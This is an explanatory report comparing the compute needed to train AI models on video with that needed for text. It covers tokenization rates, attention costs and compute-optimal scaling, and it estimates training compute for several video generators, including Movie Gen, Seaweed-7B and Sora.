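# The Compute Cost of Training AI on Video Compared with Text, and What It Implies for Progress to 2030

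## How training on video differs from training on text, and how compute is counted

Large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, get most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The model predicts some part of its data, and a program measures the error (the loss) and then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make the next prediction slightly better. The data has so far been mostly text. Video is the obvious alternative because the stock of human-written text is limited and people record enormous amounts of video. Several research groups now pretrain on it.

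Training on video uses computers that could otherwise train on text. Suppose a developer has a compute budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications on a chip) and plans a model with 10 billion parameters. To choose between text, video and a mixture, the developer needs to know how much compute a unit of each takes and how much the model gains from it. The compute is much easier to work out than the gain.

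### What a token costs

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In video, it is a patch of a frame or a small block spanning a few frames. The number of tokens in a second of video depends on the frame rate, the resolution and how much the tokenizer (the component that makes the tokens) compresses the footage. After tokenization, the arithmetic is almost the same for text and video.

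*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual rule for counting training compute. A forward pass, which sends one token through the model once, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, so the compute C needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens is C ≈ 6ND. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), derives the same factor, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying scaling, still uses it.

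With 10 billion parameters, each training token takes 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the compute budget is enough for 10 trillion tokens of either text or video. Running the trained model takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per input or output token.

N has to mean active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) explains, the calculation should include only the weights that a token passes through. The vision-language model in Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues' *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) has 9.2 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active, so using the total would overstate its compute more than sixfold.

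The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this because they worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens. In a transformer of standard proportions, attention increases the compute of the forward pass above 2N by a fraction equal to the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values it keeps for each token). For a model 5,120 wide, that is under 2% at 1,024 tokens and 53% at 32,768. At 255,000 tokens, a length at which *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) timed a video model, attention would take about four times as much compute as everything else together. Chimera itself avoids much of this because most of its layers use a substitute for attention whose compute grows only in proportion to length. For ordinary transformers on long clips, 6ND is best treated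 as a minimum. It also omits the vision encoder that many systems first run over the frames, unless someone adds it separately.

### What "compute-optimal" means

The developer could also spend the same 6 × 10²³ FLOP on a bigger model and fewer tokens. A split between model size and data is compute-optimal if no other split of the same budget gives a lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for that split by training over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit the losses with the formula

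L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the term with D is the penalty for too little data. Minimising the total while holding 6ND fixed gives the best split of compute between model size and data. All three methods suggested growing the two in roughly equal proportion.

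The usual rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is 20 tokens per parameter. For the example budget, that gives about 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of this size, Chinchilla, as a check. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which used the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The planned 10-billion-parameter model, at 1,000 tokens per parameter, is far above the optimal ratio. Developers often choose such a ratio deliberately because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The optimal ratio can also vary with data quality. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which it was lower for better data.

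Researchers have not agreed on the best ratio of tokens to parameters for visual data. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the optimum for image generators at about 200 tokens per parameter. On the example budget, that would mean roughly 22 billion parameters and 4.5 trillion tokens, although this is a long extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 10²² FLOP. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that vision needs much more data than language. For video, Ge and colleagues instead estimate that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.53 to 0.56, slightly faster than the amount of data.

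These results may conflict less than they seem to. The *Abra* figure is a ratio, while the *Chimera* figure is a rate of growth. The tokens also come from different encoders, so one token represents a different amount of picture in each. None of these results is a reliable guide to a very large video run.

Compute-optimality doesn't help in choosing between text and video, because it compares model sizes on one kind of loss. A language model's loss comes from the probability it assigned to the right word, while a video generator's loss is usually a squared distance between two sets of numbers, and there is no way to convert one into the other. The lowest possible loss on video means the best possible prediction of video, which may or may not be useful to somebody who wants help with a contract or a proof.

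### Four ways to train on video

Two developers can spend the same FLOP on the same footage and end up with quite different models, because they penalise different mistakes.

Most video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a whole clip at once. Chimera's training objective is typical. A frozen compressor shrinks the clip fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width. The training program then mixes the result with random noise in some proportion, and the model has to predict the difference between the clean clip and the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, and it applies only at the visual tokens. An error in any visible detail that survived compression therefore adds to the loss, whether the detail is the weave of a carpet or the path of a ball. The model also receives a written description of the clip, but it isn't trained to predict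 the words. Bill Peebles, head of OpenAI's Sora video team at the time, argued in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that working on all parts of the clip together lets such models keep track of objects that pass out of view.

A model can be trained on video in the standard way for text, by predicting the next token. *Emu3.5* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model with a vocabulary of 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 visual tokens. It is trained on still frames from internet videos, interleaved with transcripts of the speech, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the exact token that came next, so it gets no credit for predicting a token that stands for an almost identical patch. To keep visual tokens from dominating the training, the team halved their weight in the loss. This changes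 how much the model learns from each visual token, but training on one still takes 6 FLOP per parameter.

A third approach predicts a representation of the video, meaning lists of numbers that describe it, instead of the picture itself. In Assran, Bardes and colleagues' *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, the training program hides patches of a clip. An encoder turns the visible patches into a representation, and a second network uses it to predict the representation of the hidden patches. The loss is the distance between this prediction and the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder that sees the full clip. The loss penalizes the model for misjudging where a moving object is going, for example, but the model need not predict the position of each blade of grass, because the encoder can learn to leave that out. The encoder could also reduce the loss to zero by giving every patch the same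 representation. The slow copy, which the loss cannot adjust directly, is there to prevent this. The drawback of the method is that later uses of the model cannot recover anything the encoder leaves out.

Finally, a model can take video as input but be trained to predict only text. Models that answer questions about images or clips are usually built this way. The visual tokens serve as context, and the training program masks them out of the loss, as Shapourian and colleagues set out formally. The loss penalizes only wrong words in the caption or answer. If the caption does not mention how the cloth folded, the model is not rewarded for noticing it. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that this loss gives the model no incentive to preserve image content in the visual tokens. The model still has to process the masked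 tokens, so if a clip yields 10,000 visual tokens and its caption 100 text tokens, about 99% of the compute goes to tokens that the loss does not score.

Some researchers combine these methods. Tong and colleagues train one network to predict text word by word and to denoise video frame by frame. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, train a finished language model to predict the next visual token as a representation, with no text in the loss.

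### Spending on video and gaining from it

A developer could spend most of a budget on video and get only a better video model, so the share of compute that goes to video has to be kept separate from the effect video has on the model. In this section, video training is a *major driver* of general capability if removing it would clearly lower a leading general model's performance on tasks other than watching or making video. It is a *specialised expense* if it improves only video products, visual perception or robotics. Neither definition depends on how much the developer spent, and a slight gain on written reasoning would fit neither.

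Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of raw video. Under the 6ND rule, about half of the second model's compute went to video. The second model predicted text slightly better than the first on ordinary web pages and slightly worse on an in-house collection of notes. Half of its compute therefore had almost no effect on text prediction, which also suggests that training on video does little damage to language ability.

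Hwang and colleagues saw something similar within a single training run. Their model improved at image and video questions during the first 30% of the video training, but its scores changed by less than half a point over the rest, which used most of the compute. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a larger one might keep improving for longer.

The definition of a major driver is fairly lenient from the viewpoint of a developer with a fixed budget. It considers only the effect of removing video, but the developer would use the freed FLOP to train on more text. Tong and colleagues' text-only model had half the compute of the model it was compared with, and with the other half it would presumably have predicted text even better. Video could therefore meet the definition and still be a worse use of compute than text.

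Writers disagree about how important robotics is because they start from different ideas of what intelligence is for. Kaplan and colleagues justified their focus on language by remarking that most reasoning tasks can be expressed and tested in it. On that view, robotics is one application among many. Assran and colleagues start from the way people learn by watching and then act in unfamiliar places, so for them planning physical actions is one of the central problems. Peebles suspected that some physical agency would help a model simulate the world, but thought that video alone might be enough.

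The definitions above class robotics as a specialised capability, mainly because classing it as general would settle too easily whether video contributes to general capability. After pretraining on over a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of robot footage before it could plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. If that counts as general capability, video already contributes to it. A gain would count as general if it reached tasks that involve no camera. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gain on spatial puzzles posed purely in text, though the training data was images and text, with no video.

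## How many tokens a second of video becomes

A video token takes about as much training compute as a text token, so the compute for a second of video depends mostly on how many tokens the system divides it into, a number developers choose. The words spoken in a second make about three tokens, while the pictures from the same second can make anywhere from a handful to several thousand.

### From pixels to tokens

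A second of colour video at 768 × 768 pixels and 16 frames a second contains about 28 million numbers, because each pixel in each frame has a red, a green and a blue value. A transformer can't process these numbers individually, so every system compresses the video first.

The crudest way to reduce the number of tokens is to skip frames. A system that samples one frame a second from footage shot at 30 frames a second discards 29 of every 30. It then cuts each remaining frame into square patches, and doubling the frame's height and width gives four times as many patches. Many systems also merge neighbouring patches. *TTF* (2026), a paper on compressing video tokens, reports that the open model Qwen3-VL makes 8,192 tokens from 32 frames of 448 × 448 pixels. That is 256 tokens a frame, each covering 28 × 28 pixels after the model merges every 2 × 2 group of patches into one.

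Merging can also work across time, since most of a scene stays the same from one frame to the next. *TTF* compares each token with those near the same position in a reference frame and fuses it with the most similar one if the similarity passes a threshold. The wall behind a speaker may then need only one set of tokens for several frames. The saving shrinks when the camera pans quickly and few patches match.

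Video generators usually compress time and space together. *Movie Gen* (2024) describes a 30-billion-parameter generator from Meta that handles clips of up to 256 frames, or 16 seconds at 16 frames a second. An autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink data and restore it, reduces a 256-frame clip of 768 × 768 pixels eightfold in time, height and width, to 32 × 96 × 96 positions. The transformer then takes each 2 × 2 group of positions as one token. The clip becomes 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens, or 4,608 a second, and each token covers 16 × 16 pixels for half a second. The generator cannot save tokens by skipping most of the frames, because it has to produce smooth movement.

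Even for a generator, much of the token count depends on the choice of resolution and tokenizer. At 256 × 256 pixels, Movie Gen's scheme would give 512 tokens a second. *INFOTOK* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from NVIDIA's Cosmos tokenizer, which shrinks video only fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width, and makes each remaining position a token. Cosmos would produce 36,864 tokens a second from the 768-pixel clip, eight times Movie Gen's rate.

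### The rates in use

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, assumed that speech yields 3 tokens a second when it estimated in 2024 how much text podcasts could supply. That fits an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute.

To estimate how much images and video could add to the world's stock of training data, Epoch AI converted them into equivalent text tokens. Its central guess was 22 text tokens for an image or a second of video. The guess starts from an image tokenizer that represents a 256 × 256 image with 32 tokens. Each of those tokens is one of 2¹¹ possibilities, so it carries at most 11 bits. A typical text tokenizer has about 2¹⁶ entries, so each text token carries up to about 16 bits. The image is therefore equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens.

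Epoch AI called this estimate extremely rough and gave a plausible range of 2 to 290. For video, the low end is roughly the number of words spoken in a second, and the high end comes from another image tokenizer, which uses 256 tokens from a dictionary of 2¹⁸ entries. Using a single small still for a whole second also assumes that changes during that second add little. Epoch AI had some support for this from file sizes, since a high-resolution photograph takes about 2 megabytes and a second of high-definition video only about 0.2.

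Another problem with using the figure of 22 to count compute is that it measures how much text would hold the same number of bits. A model that used the tokenizer would still have to process all 32 tokens, so its compute would be about 45% higher than the figure implies.

Commercial models that read video use more tokens. According to Google's guide to video understanding, its Gemini models by default sample one frame a second and use about 100 tokens per second of video, or about 300 at high resolution. Google's *Media resolution* page, which covers Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, lists 70 tokens a frame by default, 280 at high resolution, and another 25 a second for sound. The sound therefore takes about eight times as many tokens as a transcript. A still image gets 1,120 tokens by default, so Gemini processes a frame of video in far less detail than the same picture sent separately.

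The GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* compares these settings on television news and reports token counts close to Google's totals. A 30-minute broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high, or about 106 and 311 a second. The small excess probably comes from the timestamps that Gemini adds. All these rates apply to videos that customers submit, and Google may have trained the models at different rates.

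Molmo2, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI introduced in *Molmo2* (2026), has a similar design. *WIRE* (2026) describes it as encoding each sampled frame separately, pooling the patches and adding each frame's time to the sequence as text. *Small Vision-Language Models are Smart Compressors for Long Video Understanding* (2026) lists 83 tokens a frame for an open 8-billion-parameter model from 2026, apparently Molmo2. That is 83 tokens a second if the model samples one frame a second, or 166 if it samples two.

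Other open models take a fixed number of frames however long the video is. *Rethinking Visual Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision with 32 frames and LLaVA-Video with 64. With a fixed number of frames, the token rate falls as the video gets longer. Qwen3-VL's 8,192 tokens for a 32-second clip amount to 256 a second. If the same 32 frames had to cover an hour, the model would get one frame about every two minutes, or 2.3 tokens a second, which is fewer than the transcript would take.

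### The compute for an hour of footage

At 6 FLOP per parameter, training a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, an hour of video becomes 360,000 tokens and takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The transcript of the same hour is 10,800 tokens and takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

| Form of the hour | Source of the rate | Tokens per second | Training FLOP | Multiple of transcript |
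|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcript | Epoch AI | 3 | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Central guess for video, in text-equivalent tokens | Epoch AI | 22 | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 7 |
| Open 8B model of 2026, at one frame a second | *Small Vision-Language Models are Smart Compressors for Long Video Understanding* | 83 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 28 |
| Gemini's default rate | Google | about 100 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 33 |
| Gemini's high-resolution rate | Google | about 300 | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ | 100 |
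| Generator at 768 × 768 pixels | *Movie Gen* | 4,608 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1,536 |

The multiples would be the same for a model of any size, because the number of parameters cancels out. With a budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the developer could train this model on about 93 million hours of transcripts, 2.8 million hours of video at Gemini's default rate, or 60,000 hours at Movie Gen's. These figures don't measure whether the extra tokens teach the model anything useful. The transcript is also an imperfect basis for comparison, since an hour of wildlife footage may contain no speech.

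These figures leave out the vision encoder's compute. Qwen3-VL's encoder processes 1,024 patches to produce 256 tokens from a frame, and merging the patches afterwards saves compute only in the language model. The encoder is usually much smaller than the language model, so leaving it out matters little at hundreds of tokens a frame, but at two or three tokens a frame it could account for much of the total compute.

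### Why long clips cost more per token

The figures for the hour also leave out attention, which makes every token dearer as the clip gets longer. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, studied how to choose the size of models like Movie Gen, which Meta trained on 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They count the training compute per token as

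C_token = ¾N(7 + n/d)

where N is the number of parameters, n the number of tokens in the clip and d the width of the model. For a very short clip, the second term is negligible and the cost is 5.25N. This is a little below the usual 6N, presumably because some of the weights in these models process the written prompt and not the video. Attention takes as much compute as everything else once n reaches seven times d.

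This correction is larger than the n/12d for language models at the same context length, mainly because a video diffusion model compares every token with every other. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, which on average make up half of the context.

Applying the formula to the hour of footage requires a width for the model with 100 billion parameters. A value of 10,240 is plausible. At Movie Gen's token rate, the compute then depends heavily on how the developer cuts up the hour:

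| Length of each clip | Tokens in a clip | Training FLOP per token | Training FLOP for the hour | Multiple of transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 73,728 | 10.65N | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 2,700 |
| 1 minute | 276,480 | 25.5N | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 6,500 |
| 1 hour | 16.6 million | about 1,220N | 2.0 × 10²¹ | about 310,000 |

The hour contains the same number of tokens in all three cases. With 16-second clips, attention raises the multiple from about 1,500 to 2,700, and processing the whole hour at once would take more than a hundred times as much compute as processing it in those clips. For the transcript, attention adds only about 9%, even if the model reads all 10,800 tokens together.

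Models that only read video use fewer tokens, which reduces the extra compute from attention but doesn't eliminate it. At 100 tokens a second, an hour of video in a single context is 360,000 tokens. By the language-model correction, attention would almost quadruple the compute, from 33 times the transcript's to about 130 times.

The formula counts operations rather than fitting a curve to experiments, so it should hold for models much larger than those Yin and colleagues trained, which had at most about a billion parameters. It assumes full attention. Developers can reduce the compute by using a substitute for full attention, like the one in *Chimera*, or by training on shorter clips. But a model that processes only 16 seconds at a time cannot learn how something in the first minute of a film leads to something in the tenth.

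### What a low rate leaves out

Sampling one frame a second can miss fast movement. A golf swing can begin and end between two samples, and Google warns that Gemini may lose detail in rapid action or quick scene changes. Small text can also be lost. With 70 tokens for a whole frame, each token covers on average more than 1% of the picture, so several words of small print may have to share one. Google recommends 280 tokens a frame for video with dense text or small details. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that pooling and merging can also erase short events and precise timestamps.

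Cutting the number of tokens lowers scores on standard tests surprisingly little. Zhang and colleagues took three video models and, without retraining them, grouped similar tokens from all frames and replaced each group with its average. The models kept 95% to 98% of their average score across five benchmarks with a tenth of the tokens, and 84% to 88% with a hundredth.

The experiment's evidence that nearly all the tokens are redundant is weaker than it looks. The benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice questions, so a model could keep a sizeable part of its score by guessing. The models had also reduced each video to 32 or 64 frames before the compression began. The full-token results therefore also lacked whatever happened between those frames, so the comparison couldn't be used to measure the effect of losing it.

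*LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026), which presents an open model, reports a different result on a benchmark where the model must locate moments within rapid, repeated motion. It compares ordinary frame sampling with a method that uses a video codec to decide where to put the tokens. A codec is the software that compresses video files, largely by storing what has changed between frames. With the same number of tokens, the codec-based input scored 9.7 points higher. The researchers built the benchmark around a task on which frame sampling was likely to do badly, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks. Still, the result suggests that a given number of tokens can preserve much more motion if the system puts them where the picture changes.

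A system can use even fewer tokens if it knows the question in advance. Tempo, the model in *Small Vision-Language Models are Smart Compressors for Long Video Understanding*, uses a small vision-language model to compress each part of a video according to its relevance to the question. It can use between 0.5 and 16 tokens a frame, and averaged about three. With a budget of about 4,000 visual tokens, it scored 67.8 on the Video-MME benchmark, against 69.9 for the open model that uses 83 tokens a frame.

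Google offers something similar in Gemini's agentic mode, where the model looks through the transcript and loads only the footage it needs. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves quality by about 7%. PPC Land, a trade news site, points out that the two figures come from different benchmarks, and that the benchmark with the largest saving had the smallest gain in accuracy.

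Neither method is much use in pretraining. There is normally no question to indicate which part of the footage matters, so the tokenizer has to work from the footage alone.

### Adaptive tokenizers

Most video tokenizers compress every clip by the same factor, so a static shot of an empty room gets as many tokens as a street fight of the same length. An adaptive tokenizer varies the number. Ye and colleagues take the principle from information theory, where the most efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more common things. Suppose there are four possible videos, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and each token can take two values. A fixed-length code needs two tokens for every video. A code that uses one token for the most common video, two for the next and three for each of the others needs 1.75 on average.

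Nobody knows the true probability of a real video, so the InfoTok system estimates it from how hard the clip is to reconstruct. It encodes the clip with the Cosmos tokenizer, decodes it and measures the error. Clips with above-average error get more tokens. Within each clip, InfoTok keeps the tokens for the parts that are hardest to reconstruct, and a small transformer learns to move information into them from the tokens InfoTok will drop. Recording which positions it kept adds about 5% to the length.

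In tests at 256 × 256 pixels, InfoTok used about 20% fewer tokens than Cosmos with nearly the same quality. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, was 30.08 decibels against 30.01 for Cosmos on one set of videos, and 25.79 against 25.92 on the other. Quality fell further when InfoTok used 44% fewer tokens than Cosmos. The Fréchet video distance, a measure of how far the reconstructions differ from real footage, rose from 49 to 70 on the first set and from 404 to 540 on the second. The paper also reports a saving of about 50%, but only against weaker fixed-rate tokenizers. Compared with ElasticTok, an earlier adaptive tokenizer, InfoTok compressed video up to 2.3 times as much for similar quality.

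A 20% saving is useful but small compared with the differences between the token rates in use. At 256 × 256 pixels and 16 frames a second, Cosmos produces 4,096 tokens a second. InfoTok would reduce that to about 3,300, still about 1,100 times as many as the transcript. The saving is measured at equal reconstruction quality, a demanding standard for a model that may not need to reproduce every visual detail. Ye and colleagues did not train a generator or a video-understanding model on the shorter sequences, so their results do not show whether such a model would learn as much from them.

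## What video models have cost to train

The token rate determines the compute for one pass over a second of footage, but the total for a training run also depends on the amount of footage, its resolution, and the number of passes over it. A few companies have disclosed enough about their video generators for outsiders to estimate the total training compute to within a factor of two or three. Published estimates for the best-known commercial generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, are little better than guesses.

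### Two ways to estimate a training run

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, describes two main methods. One counts the arithmetic, usually with the 6ND rule. The other starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30% to 50%.

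ByteDance has published everything needed for the hardware method. Its *Seaweed-7B* (2025) describes a video generator with about 7 billion parameters that took 665,000 hours of H100 time to train, with a utilisation of 38%. The H100's peak speed is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in the 16-bit number format that developers normally use for training. The conversion is then

665,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.38 ≈ 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP

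This is 1.5 times the example budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation may have varied between stages of the run, but this would change the estimate fairly little. Without ByteDance's utilisation figure, assuming the usual 30% to 50% would have given 7.1 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI prefers to count arithmetic operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. Counting probably has less of an advantage for video than for text, because the number of tokens in a clip changes between training stages and the count has to include attention.

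### Movie Gen, estimated both ways

Meta's generator is a good test because outsiders can apply both methods to it. *Movie Gen* lists how many images and clips the model saw at each stage. Multiplying these by the tokens in each, and using Yin and colleagues' formula to include attention, gives the following totals:

| Stage | Samples seen | Tokens per sample | Total tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
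| Images at 256 × 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.5 trillion | 7.9 × 10²² |
| Clips at 256 × 256 | 395 million | up to 8,192 | 3.2 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| Clips at 768 × 768 | 74 million | up to 73,728 | 5.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Whole run | 2.4 billion | | 9.2 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

The high-resolution clips were 3% of the samples but took about 77% of the compute. The 6ND rule, which leaves out attention, would give 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole run, a little over half the estimate that includes it.

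The total of 3.0 × 10²⁴ is close to a maximum for these stages, because it assumes that every clip had the largest number of tokens. Meta sorted its clips by length, and clips in the shortest group had half as many tokens as those in the longest. If every clip had been in the shortest group, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

*Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists about 1 million H100-hours for Movie Gen. The hardware method converts this to between 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% to 50% utilisation, which overlaps with the lower part of the range from counting tokens. Reaching 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a million hours would have required about 85% utilisation, which is not realistic. Either many of the clips were short or the survey's round number is too low. A range of 1.2 to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP allows for both possibilities.

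### What other developers have disclosed

The cheapest of the well-documented runs is HPC-AI Tech's Open-Sora 2.0. According to *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), one full training run took 4,160 chip-days on Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $199,600. At 40% utilisation, it used about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Much of the saving came from training at low resolution. The team found that training on a 129-frame clip was 40 times slower at 768 pixels than at 256, so it taught the model about motion mainly from low-resolution clips and spent 63% of the chip time on them. For Movie Gen, low-resolution training took less than a quarter of the compute.

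The team also started from Flux, an 11-billion-parameter image generator trained by another company, and did not count the cost of training it. Epoch AI's database includes a base model's training compute in the total for a model built on it. Flux's training compute is unknown, but Epoch AI estimates that Stable Diffusion 3, another leading image generator, took less than 10²³ FLOP. If Flux took a similar amount, the total for Open-Sora 2.0 could be as high as 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

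For Tencent's 13-billion-parameter generator, *HunyuanVideo* (2024) supplies an indirect route to an estimate. Before the main run, the team trained smaller models and fitted formulas for the best model size and amount of data at each level of compute. For the first stage of video training, the formulas are

N = 0.0189 × C^0.3618 and D = 0.0108 × C^0.6289

with N and D in billions and C in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP. Setting N to 13 gives about 7 × 10²² FLOP and 0.9 trillion tokens. The corresponding formulas for images give another 6 × 10²² FLOP. The sum, 1.3 × 10²³, assumes that Tencent followed its formulas, and it leaves out all the later stages, in which clips were longer and sharper. If those stages dominated as they did in Movie Gen, the full run took several times as much.

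Tencent's formulas also suggest that a developer with more compute should use most of it to train on more footage, since the best amount of data grows much faster than the best model size. Ge and colleagues found a nearly even split that slightly favoured model size. The results may differ because Tencent started each video model from an image model, which had already learned what things look like.

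*Wan* (2025) describes Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter video generator in enough detail to estimate the training compute per clip. A typical high-resolution training clip has 81 frames of 1,280 × 720 pixels, which the system turns into 75,600 tokens. Training on a million such clips takes about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, excluding attention, so 100 million would take about 6.4 × 10²³.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Chip time | Rental at $2 an hour | Training FLOP |
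|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Movie Gen* (Meta) | 30 billion | about 100 million clips and 1 billion images | about 1 million H100-hours | $2 million | 1.2–3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| *Seaweed-7B* (ByteDance) | 7 billion | about 100 million clips, averaging 8 seconds | 665,000 H100-hours | $1.3 million | 9.0 × 10²³ |
| *Open-Sora 2.0* (HPC-AI Tech) | 11 billion | 70 million clips | 99,840 H200-hours | $0.2 million | 1.4 × 10²³, plus Flux |
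| *HunyuanVideo* (Tencent) | 13 billion | billions of images, plus video | – | – | over 1.3 × 10²³ |
| *Wan* (Alibaba) | 14 billion | images, then images and video together | – | – | 6.4 × 10²¹ per million high-resolution clips, before attention |

These disclosures date from October 2024 to spring 2025, and open video models have not grown much in size since. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026), which compares generators for use in robotics, lists LongCat-Video, from the Chinese company Meituan, at 13.6 billion parameters, about the size of HunyuanVideo. Developers can also increase training compute without enlarging the model, by using more footage or higher resolution.

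### What the budgets leave out

The figures in the table cover only the training of the generator. Developers also have to filter the footage and write a description of each clip, usually with another AI model. ByteDance found that a model with 72 billion parameters wrote more accurate descriptions than a smaller one but was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so it trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the larger one. If each clip takes 10,000 tokens to read, describing 100 million clips with the small model takes about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is under 2% of Seaweed-7B's training compute, compared with 16% if the large model had been used.

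Experiments are probably a much bigger omission. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. The final training run of GPT-4.5, a large language model, would have cost about $1.2 billion at the top of Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price. Much of the rest presumably went to experiments and unreleased models. Video developers also run experiments, so $200,000 is a fair price for repeating Open-Sora 2.0's successful run, but not for developing the model from scratch.

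### Sora and Veo

OpenAI announced Sora in *Video generation models as world simulators*, a technical report that explicitly leaves out the details of the model and its implementation. The report gives no parameter count, token count or chip-hours, so neither of the usual methods for estimating training compute works.

Epoch AI nevertheless includes Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 in a mid-2025 list of 33 models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It labels all three "Speculative" and gives no figure for any of them. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI's and Google's models probably passed the threshold because Movie Gen used slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP, people prefer the output of Sora and Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies have more compute than Meta had used.

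This argument's premise looks wrong. By the stage-by-stage count above, Movie Gen used at most about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Meta also trained a 7-billion-parameter upsampler and a 13-billion-parameter audio model, but those models and the fine-tuning would have had to use twice the compute of the main run to bring the total near 10²⁵. If that count is right, a competitor could have used three times as much compute as Movie Gen, produced clearly better video and still stayed below the threshold.

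Video quality is also a poor guide to compute. ByteDance reports that Seaweed-7B matches or beats some much larger models that used far more chip time. HPC-AI Tech makes a similar claim for Open-Sora 2.0, based partly on human ratings of videos from 100 prompts. Both companies were judging their own models, so their claims deserve some caution. But even if these models are slightly worse than claimed, they show that better data and methods can make up for a large difference in compute. OpenAI and Google could have had better methods than Meta as well as more chips.

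Epoch AI has tested this kind of inference on language models, where it can compare scores on many standard benchmarks with known training compute. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For video, it had no standard benchmarks and essentially one model to compare against, so the error is probably larger.

OpenAI's budget is very weak evidence of how much compute Sora used. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, or about 0.3% of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. OpenAI could easily have afforded the run, but it could also have afforded one ten times larger or spent the money on language models.

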